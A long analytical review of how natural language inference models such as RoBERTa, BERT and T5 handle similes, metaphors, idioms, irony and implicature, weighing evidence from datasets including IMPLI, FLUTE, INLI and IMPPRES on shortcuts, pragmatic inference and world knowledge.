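HANS may also exaggerate the problem. Its sentences use passives, relative clauses and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so a model can fail on them because the grammar is unfamiliar. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares HANS with MNLI's non-entailed pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. Models scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI ones.

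The strict overlap rule covers only hypotheses made entirely of the premise's words, so it rarely applies to figurative pairs. A literal paraphrase of a metaphor adds at least one new word, such as "help" for "fertilize". A model could still lean towards "entailment" when most of the words match. The antonym swaps in the 2021 similes and metaphors guard against that tendency, and RoBERTa scored well above 50% on both, so it can't have relied mainly on word overlap there.

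Spotting antonyms would not have been enough either, because the antonym in these pairs is the opposite of a word the premise doesn't contain. "Hitler skittered off like an enthusiastic sloth" includes neither "slowly" nor "fast", so the model had to connect the sloth with one of them. For many of the metaphors, though, the model may have needed only to match favourable words with each other. "Fertilize" and "help" are both favourable in most contexts, so it could match them without knowing what fertilizer does.

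### The ironic tweets

The two sets on ironic meaning are much more vulnerable to these shortcuts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had already suggested that antonyms might explain RoBERTa's high scores on them.

The rewrites contain many antonyms and negations. Ghosh and colleagues ran their strategy detectors over both datasets to count how the writers had turned irony into plain speech. In the crowd-written set, 40.0% of the strategies they found were simple antonyms ("great" to "terrible"), 29.1% were simple negation ("love" to "do not love"), and 16.3% combined an antonym or a negation with weaker sentiment ("I love it" to "I don't like it"). These three groups make up 85% of the strategies in the crowd-written set and 84% in SIGN, which has more antonyms and fewer negations.

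Negation and antonyms are different clues. Negation appears in the hypothesis, and a model trained on MNLI has learned to associate it with contradiction regardless of the premise. It cannot explain the whole score, because at most about half the strategies could involve a negation. Antonyms require comparing the premise with the hypothesis, since "terrible" only signals a contradiction if the tweet has said "great". That comparison requires knowledge of word meaning, which a model also needs for ordinary literal entailment.

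A high score on the irony test cannot show that a model understands what an ironic speaker means. A reader who missed the irony in the tweet praising Ed Davey as a speaker would still choose the correct label, not-entailment, for the rewrite that calls him boring, while a reader who caught it might well choose entailment, because the tweet does convey that Davey is boring.

One tweet complains about having to read "70ish+ pages today" and adds the hashtag #great. The rewrite makes the same complaint and ends "This is bad." RoBERTa answered "entailment" and was marked wrong, although someone who recognised the sarcasm could reasonably give the same answer. This pair alone doesn't show whether RoBERTa detected the sarcasm or only matched the repeated words. Another error suggests that RoBERTa used negation as a shortcut. The premise was "Life was never been perfect and would never be", and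 RoBERTa rejected a hypothesis that only corrected its grammar. A rule based on word overlap would have accepted that pair, but a rule that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction would have rejected it.

In *FLUTE*, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022), including Muresan, attributed the 95% score to simple cues such as negation and antonyms, which crowd workers tend to produce when they translate sarcasm. They redesigned the sarcasm test by reversing the procedure. GPT-3, a large language model, wrote a plain paraphrase of a literal sentence, and workers then edited the paraphrase to make it sarcastic. One premise says that the neighbours are always arguing in the shared hallway. The entailed hypothesis calls this "so annoying", and the sarcastic one, labelled a contradiction, calls it "so pleasant". The premise contains neither word, so a model can't find the contradiction by matching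 opposites and has to know that a hallway argument is unpleasant.

The new design introduced a different clue. All the literal sentences describe negative emotions, such as anger or embarrassment, so a cheerful hypothesis is nearly always a contradiction. A model fine-tuned on these pairs could learn to label cheerful hypotheses as contradictions without looking at the premise. Having a language model write the data doesn't remove the risk, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) documents similar giveaways in entailment data that such models wrote.

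### IMPLI

*IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022) is a better test of the shortcuts because its non-entailed pairs are more than antonym swaps. It has 24,029 semi-automatically generated pairs and 1,831 that two linguistics graduate students wrote by hand. The premise of each pair contains an idiom or metaphor.

For the idioms, Stowe and colleagues started from three existing collections of sentences with phrases like "in hot water", each marked as figurative or literal. They took definitions from online dictionaries and had the students correct them, which gave 697 definitions that could replace their idioms in a sentence. Replacing a figurative idiom with its definition produces a sentence that the original entails. For example, "Beer sales are feeling the pinch" entails "Beer sales are suffering a hardship".

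They made non-entailed idiom pairs in four ways:

- **Literal sentences.** A program put the definition into a sentence that used the phrase literally. "Pour in the soup" became "Pour in trouble".
- **Invented definitions.** The students wrote a wrong meaning that might sound right to someone who had never heard the idiom, such as "tailor" for "man of the cloth". A program put it into figurative sentences, so that a cast "taking a bow" became a cast "apologizing".
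- **Antonyms.** The students replaced the key words of a correct definition with their opposites, as the 2021 team had done. "Alison makes the grade for Scotland" became "Alison fails for Scotland".
- **Free rewriting.** The students wrote a new sentence that kept as many of the premise's words as possible but lost the figurative meaning. "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" became "The girl kicked the bucket on the right".

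For metaphors, a program made entailed pairs by replacing the metaphorical word with a literal one ("blow your paycheck" to "waste your paycheck"). The students also wrote entailed paraphrases and non-entailed rewrites by hand. One rewrite changed "You must adhere to the rules" to "You must adhere the rules to the wall".

Stowe and colleagues also checked the labels of the automatic pairs. Each student judged 100 pairs from each of three groups, and an expert settled the disagreements. The labels were right for 88% of the entailed idioms, 90% of the non-entailed idioms and 97% of the entailed metaphors. About one automatic idiom pair in ten is therefore mislabeled, so even a perfect model would score only about 90% on those pairs. They didn't report a similar check on the hand-written pairs and relied on the writers' expertise.

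They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on MNLI, with contradiction and neutral merged, and averaged five runs of each. On MNLI's own test pairs, the smaller scored about 88% and the larger 90%. These are their accuracies on IMPLI, in percent:

| Pairs | Correct label | Number | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, automatic, correct definition | Entailment | 16,652 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
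| Idioms, automatic, literal sentence | Not-entailment | 886 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Idioms, automatic, invented definition | Not-entailment | 6,116 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Idioms, hand-written paraphrase | Entailment | 532 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| Idioms, antonym swap | Not-entailment | 375 | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| Idioms, hand-written rewrite | Not-entailment | 254 | 31.1 | 34.8 |
| Metaphors, automatic | Entailment | 375 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
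| Metaphors, hand-written paraphrase | Entailment | 388 | 81.8 | 87.1 |
| Metaphors, hand-written rewrite | Not-entailment | 282 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

Each row contains only one label, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% on some rows and zero on others, and the rows are informative only in pairs. RoBERTa-large distinguished correct paraphrases from incorrect rewrites far better for metaphors than for idioms. For metaphors, it accepted 87.1% of the correct paraphrases and 16.0% of the incorrect rewrites. For idioms, it accepted 88.9% of the correct, hand-written paraphrases and 65.2% of the incorrect rewrites.

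Mislabelled pairs can't account for the low idiom scores. Even if one in ten of the invented-definition pairs has the wrong label, a model that understood the idioms would still score about 90% on those pairs, not 41.8%. More training data of the same kind wouldn't easily solve the problem either, since adding idiom pairs to MNLI brought only small gains.

### Why overlap alone doesn't explain the gap

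Word overlap alone doesn't explain RoBERTa's errors on the non-entailed rewrites. Stowe and colleagues told the writers to keep overlap high for both idioms and metaphors, so a model that accepted any hypothesis resembling its premise should have done badly on both. Yet RoBERTa-large scored 34.8% on the idiom rewrites and 84.0% on the metaphor rewrites. Each group had more than 250 pairs, so the 49-point difference can't be due to chance. Something about the idioms, or the way the students rewrote them, made those pairs harder.

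This argument depends on word overlap being about the same in both groups, and the instruction to the writers is weak evidence for that. Six published examples from the dataset give some further evidence that the groups are similar. The three idiom rewrites each change one word ("think twice" to "score twice", "weathered the storm" to "calmed the storm", "went to ground" to "went to party"). Two of the three metaphor rewrites also change one word, such as "gun" to "mule" in a sentence about a gun that kicks back, and the third changes two. However, six examples chosen for a paper may not represent all 536 pairs.

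In an appendix, Stowe and colleagues also measured overlap directly, using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. They plotted it separately for correct and incorrect answers. The non-entailed pairs had extremely high overlap, higher than in MNLI, and RoBERTa often wrongly labelled those with the smallest distances as entailed. Stowe and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa still relied on overlap when classifying pairs with idioms.

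The appendix supports a role for overlap, but it pools idioms and metaphors, so it can't show whether the two were equally matched. Only 282 of the 7,913 non-entailed pairs in IMPLI, less than 4%, are metaphors. If the plot includes every pair, metaphor pairs with quite different distances would hardly show up. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) reports an average distance of about 12 for IMPLI's metaphors but doesn't cover the idioms. So overlap was similar by design but never matched exactly. It would take a large hidden difference in overlap to produce the whole 49-point gap, but a small one could account for some of it.

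RoBERTa-large got 77.7% of the antonym swaps right, more than twice its score on the free rewrites, so an idiom in the premise doesn't by itself make the model fail. Stowe and colleagues suggest that the antonym works as a marker of non-entailment despite the overlap. It can't be a simple marker, though, because the premise usually doesn't contain the opposite word. To reject "Alison fails for Scotland", the model must at least loosely associate making the grade with success.

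Overlap could explain part of this too. The published antonym swaps drop the idiom from the hypothesis, while the free rewrites keep most of it, so the swaps may share fewer words with their premises. The invented definitions are a fairer comparison because they generally replace the idiom too. RoBERTa-large scored only 41.8% on those. It usually rejected hypotheses that said the opposite of the idiom, but usually accepted ones that were wrong in some other way. This is consistent with the model having learned whether an idiom is positive or negative, but often not what it means. For example, knowing only that performers take a bow at the end of a show gives no strong reason to rule out "apologizing" as the meaning of "taking a bow".

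On the literal sentences, RoBERTa-large accepted nearly half of the pairs like "Pour in the soup" and "Pour in trouble" as entailments. It may have been responding to the shared words, or it may have learned that "in the soup" means "in trouble" and applied that meaning to literal uses. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the metaphor rewrites are also strange sentences in their own right. Nobody would say "You must adhere the rules to the wall", and a model might reject it for its oddness without considering the metaphor. "The girl kicked the bucket on the right", however, is a normal sentence. If oddness helped RoBERTa with the metaphors, the gap overstates how much better it handled them. A hypothesis-only model trained on MNLI could have tested this easily, but Stowe and colleagues don't report one.

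## Do the models fail because their training data rarely needs pragmatic inference?

Chakrabarty and colleagues blamed RoBERTa's mistakes partly on missing pragmatic inference. Havaldar and colleagues later suggested that such a weakness might come from the standard datasets, which contain few pairs that require a reader to go beyond the text and so give models little practice. These are separate claims, since a model could lack the skill for some other reason, or have it despite the lack of practice. For irony, the evidence for the first claim is a list of mistakes that the labels make hard to interpret.

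### The irony errors

Chakrabarty and colleagues read through RoBERTa's mistakes on ironic meaning and found that most involved rewrites that did more than swap in an antonym or add "not":

- Some tweets were rhetorical questions. "Nice having finals on birthday?" became a statement that the writer does not like finals.
- Some rewrites required a pragmatic inference. The tweet about making $174 this month and buying a yacht became "I don't make much money".
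- Some rewrites expressed a wish. A tweet claiming to be glad of some news became a wish that the writer had heard it sooner.

RoBERTa also often failed when the tweet contained an irony marker, a signal that the writer is not serious. One tweet compared the smell of a shoe to a bed of roses, another spelled "great" as "grrrrreat", and a third ended with the hashtag #notinthemood.

These kinds of rewrite are uncommon. A linguist analysed 500 of the crowd-written pairs for Ghosh and colleagues and found that 5.2% turned a question into a statement, 3.2% used a pragmatic inference and 2.8% expressed a wish. If most of RoBERTa's mistakes fall on these pairs, which make up about a ninth of the sample, the rewrites probably affect its answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

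### What the irony labels reward

None of the crowd-written pairs is labelled as an entailment, so RoBERTa's roughly 250 mistakes on them are all cases where it predicted that the tweet entails the meaning a human reader took from it. This follows from the label counts that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, though they do not discuss it.

The yacht tweet shows the consequences. The premise is that the writer made $174 this month and is going to buy a yacht, and the hypothesis is "I don't make much money". Four kinds of reader would fare as follows:

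| Reader | Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the tweet literally | Anyone who can buy a yacht has plenty of money | Not-entailment | Right |
| Sees the joke | The yacht is a sarcastic comment on poor pay | Entailment | Wrong |
| Ignores the yacht | $174 is very little for a month's work | Entailment | Wrong |
| Looks for negation | The hypothesis contains "don't" | Not-entailment | Right |

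RoBERTa answered "entailment". It may have detected the joke, or it may only have associated $174 with a small sum. Either way, the answer is poor evidence that it lacks pragmatic inference, because a reader with perfect pragmatic inference would have given the same one. The same is true of the other examples in the list. For instance, someone who understood the question about finals would agree that the writer does not like them.

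The pairs that RoBERTa got right are better evidence that it reads irony literally. If the intended meaning counted as entailed, as it does for the similes and metaphors, RoBERTa's accuracy on the crowd-written set would fall from 94.76% to 5.24%. Some of the pairs it labelled as not entailed would still be reasonable calls, since a reader who sees only "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)" may not know that the writer is joking. Ghosh and colleagues judged that 61.3% of their ironic tweets leave out either the feeling or the situation it contrasts with, so the reader has to supply it. In the other 38.7%, about 1,840 pairs, the tweet contains both. Even if all 250 pairs that RoBERTa labelled as entailed were among these, it labelled the intended meaning as entailed in only about one in seven of them.

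This does not show why RoBERTa answered as it did. It may not have detected the irony, it may have learned from MNLI to judge sentences by their ordinary sense, or the antonyms and negations may have been enough to trigger a rejection. *R^3* (2020), a program that writes sarcasm, depends on the same literal reading. To find a situation that clashes with a cheerful remark, it runs an MNLI-trained RoBERTa on the remark paired with each candidate situation and picks the situation with the highest contradiction score.

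Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the 2021 convention in *FLUTE*, labelling every sarcastic hypothesis a contradiction on the grounds that sarcasm is the opposite of the literal meaning. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) label figurative pairs the other way round in *VakyArth*, which tests prompted language models on Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Hindi example, a teacher tells a pupil that he has "conquered a fort" by passing an exam, a common form of praise. Under their convention, the hypothesis that he won a real fort would be a contradiction. A model that reads literally therefore gets such pairs wrong, whereas the 2021 irony labels reward it. When the correct label was contradiction, the models answered "entailment" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1%. *VakyArth* includes other indirect speech as well as figures of speech, so these numbers don't measure performance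 on irony, but the mistakes are at least ones a literal reader would make.

### The Implied NLI dataset

Havaldar and colleagues looked to the training data for the source of the weakness. They kept the usual three labels but divided entailment into two kinds. An explicit entailment follows directly from the words and grammar, for example through a synonym or a pronoun. An implied entailment also depends on logical reasoning, world knowledge, conversational pragmatics or figurative language. In their opening example, a man reads the peer reviews of a paper and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake". The explicit entailment is that he read the reviews, and the implied one is that they were unpleasant.

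The definition of implied entailment covers more than pragmatic inference. Havaldar and colleagues explain the missing step in one example from each of their four sources. They name logical reasoning once, pragmatics once and world knowledge twice, so a model that does badly on implied entailments could lack any of the three.

The Implied NLI dataset, or INLI, draws on four collections in which people had already recorded an implied meaning. Two contain questions with indirect answers, and two describe social situations and the norm that applies. A language model, Gemini-Pro, turned 10,000 of these records into premises with implied hypotheses. In one source, Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party, and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." The source records the meaning as "No", and Gemini-Pro expanded this to "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening."

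Gemini-Pro then edited each implied hypothesis to produce three more, one for each remaining label. In the party example, the explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be too tired, the neutral hypothesis is that the party will take place outside, and the contradiction is that Sophie is excited to attend. This was meant to keep the four hypotheses similar in style, because in earlier attempts the contradictions nearly always contained a negation. Gemini-Pro also paraphrased most of the hypotheses to remove remaining clues to the label. The finished dataset has 40,000 pairs. The six researchers checked 200 of them, with three judging each pair, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 93.5%.

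### Few examples, low scores

Havaldar and colleagues used INLI to test both parts of their argument. They first trained a classifier, built on the language model T5-XXL, to distinguish implied entailments from explicit ones, and ran it on the entailments in four existing datasets. These were SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, which is a collection of pairs that existing models got wrong, and WANLI, which crowd workers and a language model produced together. They then trained a separate copy of T5-XXL on each dataset and tested it on INLI's entailed pairs.

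| Training data | Entailments classified as implied | Accuracy on implied entailments | Accuracy on explicit entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.33% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 3.68% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 5.48% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| ANLI | 15.66% | 71.4% | 98.3% |

One study concluded that the standard datasets contain too few implied entailments to teach a model to recognise them. The model trained on ANLI, which has the most implied entailments, did best.

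However, the other three rows don't fit this pattern. SNLI has two and a half times MNLI's share of implied entailments, yet the model trained on SNLI scored slightly lower than the one trained on MNLI. The argument therefore depends on ANLI, which also differs from the others in other ways. Its pairs fooled earlier models, so they probably discourage shortcuts too, and the model trained on it also did best on explicit entailments.

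Havaldar and colleagues describe a score of about 50% as "randomly guessing", but every pair in that column is an entailment. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100%, and one that guessed among three labels would score about 33%. The MNLI model accepted a little over half of the implications, which is its recall. To show whether it could tell implications from other hypotheses, they would also have to report how often it accepted the neutral and contradicted ones. Without those figures, the ANLI model's higher score could partly mean that it accepted hypotheses of any kind more readily.

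The shares are also uncertain because the classifier, which was right on 97.3% of INLI's own test pairs, might be less accurate on other datasets. Two of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions, 20 from each dataset, half of them "implied" and half "explicit". They agreed with 92.0% of the decisions overall and 88.9% of those for MNLI, the lowest rate among the four datasets.

An error rate of 11% could greatly change the estimated share of implied entailments, because the classifier calls over 96% of the entailments explicit. If one in nine of its MNLI decisions is wrong in each category, the true share of implied entailments is about 14%, not 3.68%. If all its errors were among the "implied" decisions, the share would be about 2.9%, and if they were all among the "explicit" ones, about 25%. Twenty pairs are too few to tell which estimate is closest.

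A hand count gives some support for the low figure, but it also found many disputed cases. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, asked three experts in semantics and pragmatics to look for implicatures and presuppositions in 200 MNLI pairs. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "Jo's cat yawned" assumes that Jo has a cat. At least two of the experts agreed on only three implicatures and eight presuppositions, but at least one expert saw one or the other in 42% of the pairs.

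### Whether an implication counts as an entailment

Williams and colleagues required that an entailed sentence in MNLI be "definitely correct", which may also explain why a model trained on it doesn't label implied sentences as entailed. Sophie's reply makes it likely that she would prefer to stay at home, but she could have gone on to say, "I am too tired, but I'd love to come anyway." Under that requirement, a careful worker could well label the implied hypothesis neutral, and a model trained on such labels would learn to do the same.

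Under the 2005 definition of textual entailment, which is based on what people would typically infer, more of these hypotheses would count as entailed. INLI's annotators had instructions to accept them. Their 94% agreement on implied entailments shows that people can apply the new convention consistently, but not that MNLI's workers would have chosen the same labels.

MNLI annotators often disagreed about such inferences. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 450 MNLI pairs, each judged by 100 people. In one premise, a speaker says, "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. For the hypothesis that Sir James thinks it is absurd, 63 people chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. They regard neutral as a legitimate answer because the nod makes it likely that Sir James agrees, but he does not say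 so.

They treat implicatures as a further source of disagreement, because speakers can cancel them. In one example, the premise is that souvenir shops all over Egypt sell cheap papyrus and that "some of the most authentic" is on sale at the Pharaonic Village. The hypothesis is that the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. The hypothesis is false if "some" implies "not all", and undetermined otherwise. The annotators split almost evenly between contradiction and neutral. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise treats implicature as a kind of ambiguity in the sentences, which readers can reasonably interpret differently.

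Researchers could apply one convention throughout, but which one depends on what they want entailment to measure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the practice of settling labels by vote "entailment by democracy". It accepts the practice for studying how people use language, but not for judging whether an inference is correct. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) avoids the choice by giving each sentence two vectors, one for its explicit meaning and one for its implicit meaning. A hypothesis can then follow from a sentence's implicit meaning without following from its explicit meaning.

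The loose convention is hard to avoid for figurative language because, on Grice's account, the intended meaning of a metaphor is itself an implicature. Anyone who counts "The tax cut will help the economy" as entailed by its metaphorical version has accepted some implicatures as entailments and needs a reason to exclude others.

### What training on implications changes

Scores rose sharply once Havaldar and colleagues trained models on INLI. T5-XXL labelled 92.4% of the test pairs correctly, and 88.5% of the implied entailments, which it had to separate from explicit ones.

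They also tested whether this training would hurt performance on ordinary pairs. They trained T5-XXL on all four older datasets, and then briefly on INLI with its two kinds of entailment merged. Accuracy on INLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%. Accuracy on MNLI went from 91.6% to 91.4%, and the changes on the other three were about a point or less.

The models may have improved quickly because they learned to draw new inferences, or because they could already draw them and learned that these now counted as entailments. If they had learned only the new convention, their accuracy should hold up when the subject matter changes. In four-way labelling, a model trained on the conversations scored 96.5% on conversations and 69.5% on the social situations. A model trained on the social situations scored 91.3% on those and 79.6% on the conversations. These drops suggest that the models learned a good deal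 that was specific to their training material. They still did far better than guessing on the other material, but similar wording may have helped, since Gemini-Pro wrote the hypotheses for both halves.

There is some evidence that the wording of INLI's hypotheses contains cues to the label. A model trained on INLI that saw only the hypotheses recognised 68.4% of the implied entailments, more than the MNLI-trained model recognised when given both the premise and the hypothesis. Havaldar and colleagues point out that their overall hypothesis-only accuracy, 59.5%, is in line with older datasets. But those datasets have serious artifacts themselves, so the comparison isn't very reassuring.

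Havaldar and colleagues did not test their models on similes, metaphors or irony, so their results can't show that practice with implications helps with figurative pairs. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Understand the Implication*. They trained small language models to decide whether an indirect answer to a question means yes or no. For example, someone asks whether an area of New York is crowded and busy, and the reply is "It never sleeps." Some versions learned from the correct labels alone, while others also learned from short explanations, mostly written by GPT-4o-mini.

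They then tested their best model, Gemma2-2B, on tasks it had not trained on, including FLUTE, another figurative entailment set called FigQA, and the implicature and presupposition pairs that Jeretič and colleagues had built. These are its F1 scores:

| Training | Indirect answers | FigQA | FLUTE | Implicature and presupposition pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 39.2 |
| Labels only | 82.2 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 44.3 |
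| Labels and explanations | 93.3 | 63.7 | 76.4 | 46.7 |

Training with explanations improved the model by almost 24 points on indirect answers but by less than two on either figurative set. Training with labels alone lowered its scores on both figurative sets. Sravanthi and colleagues report a larger benefit from explanations because they measure it against these lower scores.

These results count against the idea that models struggle with figurative pairs mainly because they have had little practice with pragmatic inference. They don't rule it out, because they come from one small model, and indirect yes-or-no answers are a narrow kind of practice. Prompting is another way to encourage pragmatic inference, and *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes Grice's theory in the prompt.

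### Implicatures that MNLI did not teach

If models could learn pragmatic inference only from entailment pairs, a model trained on MNLI should not draw kinds of implicature that are rare in MNLI. Jeretič and colleagues tested this with IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 pairs generated automatically from templates.

The first half concerns scalar implicatures. Some words form a scale from weaker to stronger, such as "some" and "all". A speaker who says Jo ate some of the cake suggests that Jo did not eat all of it, because a cooperative speaker who knew Jo had eaten it all would have said so. As with other implicatures, the speaker can still add, "In fact, Jo ate all of it."

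Jeretič and colleagues gave each of these pairs two labels instead of choosing one convention. For "Jo ate some of the cake" and "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", the logical label is neutral and the pragmatic label is entailment. Consistently matching either set of labels is reasonable, but a model that matches neither probably gets the meanings of the words wrong. They also included control pairs, such as "all" against "none", for which the logical and pragmatic labels are both contradiction.

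Jeretič and colleagues tested three models trained on MNLI, and only the larger version of BERT handled all the controls well. On the pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic labels, 36% matched the logical ones and 9% matched neither. It therefore drew many of these implicatures without having learned them from MNLI, where experts had found no clear example of this kind in the 200 pairs they examined. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that the knowledge came from pretraining, since people write ordinary text assuming that readers can make such inferences.

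BERT did not draw pragmatic inferences consistently, though. It gave the pragmatic answer less often when a sentence contained a negation, and less often on pairs that set "some" against "not all" than on pairs that set "some" against "all". The shortcut that treats "not" in a hypothesis as a sign of contradiction could contribute to this, because it would make BERT less likely to accept "Jo didn't eat all of the cake".

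In the presupposition tests, BERT always predicted that "Jo's cat went" entails that Jo has a cat. It usually made the same prediction when the premise was the question "Did Jo's cat go?", while mostly predicting correctly that the question doesn't entail that the cat went. But it almost never predicted entailment for presuppositions about number, such as the presupposition of "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers bloomed. The simplest of the three models, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignores word order, also correctly predicted many presuppositions of questions and negated sentences. Some of this success may therefore need little more than detecting a word such as "Jo's".

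These results show that a shortage of examples in MNLI does not by itself prevent a model from making a pragmatic inference. They are weaker evidence about figurative language, because the inference from "some" to "not all" is tied to a particular word and works in much the same way whatever the subject. To interpret a new metaphor, a reader has to work out which property the speaker had in mind, and no single word signals that property.

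BERT failed on the other scales for a different reason. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and also "good" and "excellent". A listener infers "not excellent" from "good" only by knowing that "excellent" is the stronger word, so BERT lacked the word knowledge that this pragmatic inference requires.

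## Do the models fail because they lack world knowledge?

BERT's mistakes on "good" and "excellent" came from missing word knowledge. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that many of RoBERTa's mistakes on similes also came from missing knowledge, mostly about how things look and behave. Their evidence is a few contrasting examples, which other explanations fit about as well.

### The simile and metaphor errors

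In one simile, someone wakes to find the whole family "lying like gray slabs of cement". RoBERTa predicted that this does not entail that the family is unconscious, but it did predict that a face "turning like a ripening tomato" entails that the face is turning red. The 2021 team thought that the cement simile requires knowledge of the physical world, while RoBERTa could solve the tomato simile by associating "tomato" with "red".

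For metaphors, they pointed to the difference between conventional and novel ones. RoBERTa correctly judged that "sudden fame kindled her ego" entails that fame increased her ego, but it failed on a novel metaphor in which the night sky "flurried with the massive bombardment".

The other published mistakes don't fit this account well. RoBERTa did not infer that a guardian angel who is like "a nerd at a comic convention" is too enthusiastic, and it accepted that someone treated like "a social pariah" was considered ordinary. Both cases require social knowledge and have little to do with how things look. Among the metaphors, it accepted "remembered" as the meaning of "effaced", an uncommon verb but hardly a novel metaphor. It also accepted that an avalanche that "polvarized" everything in its way had protected those things. "Polvarized" is a misspelling of "pulverized", so that mistake is weak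 evidence about how the model handles metaphor.

The main examples have weaknesses too. People who lie like slabs of cement could be dead, or just very still, so a careful reader might label "unconscious" neutral. The hypothesis for the flurrying sky is itself figurative ("doused"), so RoBERTa had to match one metaphor with another.

### Facts, associations or rare words

Suppose the label is right and RoBERTa did misread the cement simile. It may not know that slabs of cement lie still. It may know this but rely on which words usually occur together, and "cement" probably occurs with "hard" far more often than with "unconscious". Or the wording may be so rare in the pretraining text that the network learned little about it. Each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't:

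| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa lacks the fact | It also fails on literal pairs that depend on the fact, and stating the fact in the premise corrects the mistake |
| RoBERTa relies on word associations | It picks the property that most often goes with the vehicle, even when the topic calls for another |
| The wording is rare | A common word with the same meaning corrects the mistake, and the rare word causes mistakes in literal sentences too |

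A sleeping person can be like a slab of cement because they don't move, and a stale loaf can be like one because it is hard. A model that relies on association would choose the same property for both. The 2021 team ran none of these tests, but other studies cover parts of them.

### What language models know about objects

The 2021 team supported their reading with *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020). Adam Poliak worked on both studies. Weir and colleagues gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences with a missing noun, such as "A ___ has fur, is big, and has claws", and looked at which nouns the models predicted. They took the properties from a psychological study in which people described 638 everyday concepts, and tested 266 of those concepts with one to ten properties each.

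They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 if the right noun is its first guess, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on, and these scores are averaged. RoBERTa-large scored 0.23 when given one property. When given ten, every model scored between 0.5 and 0.85, although the properties don't always single out one animal or object. The models had clearly learned a great deal about ordinary things from text alone.

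RoBERTa-large did worse when the clues were all visual ("has fur") than when they concerned what a thing does ("eats fish") or general facts about it ("is found in forests"). The 2021 team relied on this result, but Weir and colleagues point out another possible cause in their own data. The average visual property there belongs to about six concepts and the average non-visual one to about three, so a visual clue leaves more candidates even for someone who knows everything about animals.

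Similes also require the opposite step, from the object to the property. Weir and colleagues tested this by asking the models to complete "Everyone knows that a bear has ___". People most often say fur. RoBERTa-large's five likeliest answers were teeth, claws, eyes, ears and horns. Most of these are true of bears, but a speaker who compares a man to a bear is unlikely to mean any of them. A model can therefore have many facts about an object and still miss the one that a simile depends on.

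*Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tests this step directly on 1,633 similes. In each one, the shared property is hidden and the model chooses from four options. For "The old man walks as ___ as a tortoise", the options are young, little, slow and quick. About half the similes come from general text and the rest from quizzes written by teachers.

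Guessing would score 25%. He and colleagues also tried four older methods that choose the property whose word is most closely associated with the other words in the simile. The best of these scored 31.0% on the general text and 53.9% on the quizzes. RoBERTa-large, with no training on the task, scored 79.0% and 87.4%, while people scored 87.6% and 93.6% on a sample. Simple word association therefore can't account for most of what RoBERTa gets right. Hiding the topic or the vehicle lowered the models' accuracy more than hiding a random word did, so they were using both, not just the vehicle's usual property.

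These results make total ignorance an unlikely explanation for RoBERTa's mistakes about familiar objects. They don't prove that it has factual knowledge in the way people do. It learned from text alone, so whatever knowledge it has of tortoises began as patterns among words.

### Novel metaphors and rare words

RoBERTa scores well on the common metaphors in IMPLI, which fits the 2021 team's impression that conventional metaphors are easier. But novel metaphors also tend to contain rare words, which could explain the difference.

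Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured the overlap using 15,155 metaphorical words in English sentences. They compared crowd workers' novelty scores for the metaphors with how rare each word is in general English and with its surprisal, −log p(word | the words before it), which is high when a language model assigns the word a low probability in that place.

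Rarity tracked novelty better than surprisal did for all eight sizes of language model tested. The rank correlation between rarity and novelty was 0.66, where 1 would mean that both rankings were identical. Surprisal from the smallest model came closest, at 0.45. In a random pair of one novel and one conventional metaphor, the novel one would contain the rarer word about 90% of the time.

At one point in the smallest model's training, after only 128 steps, surprisal predicted novelty almost as well as rarity did, with a correlation of 0.62. But surprisal's correlation with word frequency was 0.95 at that stage. The model had learned little beyond which words are common, and that was enough to predict novelty quite well.

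Momen and Zarrieß did not test entailment, but their result undermines the contrast between "flurried" and "kindled". RoBERTa may have failed because the metaphor was new, or because the model had rarely seen the verb in any sense. The mistakes on "effaced" and "polvarized" suggest that unfamiliar words alone can cause errors. A fairer test would use novel metaphors made of common words, such as "The arrested water shone and danced," a sentence in their data from a novel by A. S. Byatt. If a model failed on sentences like this but handled literal sentences with rare verbs, the novelty of the metaphor would be the likelier cause.

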